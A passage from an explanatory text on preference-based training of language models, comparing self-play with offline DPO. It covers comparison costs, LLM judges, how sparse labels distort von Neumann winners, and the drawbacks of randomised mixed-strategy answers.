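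Self-play also needs many more comparisons. Five responses per prompt form ten pairs, so three rounds on 40,000 prompts require 1.2 million comparisons, while offline DPO with one pair per prompt requires 40,000. Human labeling would be too expensive at that scale, so developers use a preference model or an LLM judge. PROSPER queried its judge five times for each comparison on each checklist item.

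Sparse data remain a problem because a von Neumann winner depends on which response wins each pair. Suppose a developer collects one label for each pair in the unequal cycle and solves the game for those labels. In 34% of cases the labels form a loop, and the solution is an equal mixture of the three responses. In the rest, the solution is a single response, which is A in 36% of all cases, C in 24% and B in 6%. No set of labels produces the true winner, which puts two thirds of the probability on C.

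A missing comparison can cause the same error in these methods as in DPO. Without the A–B comparison, a Bradley-Terry preference model would rank B first, as DPO does, and the solution would be always to answer B. A more flexible preference model could represent the correct answer, but it would have no labels to learn it from.

Finally, a von Neumann winner may have to be a random mix of responses. Liu and colleagues note that, without ties or a Condorcet winner, the mix must include at least three. In the medical example, each annotator would get their favourite answer a third of the time and their least favourite a third of the time. Always giving answer A would produce one best, one middle and one worst result among the three annotators, so randomising shares out the bad results without making them less common. A user who asks the same question twice may also get different answers. If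 the developer avoids this by always choosing the most likely response, the guarantee no longer holds. In the unequal cycle, the model would always answer C, which loses to B 60% of the time.
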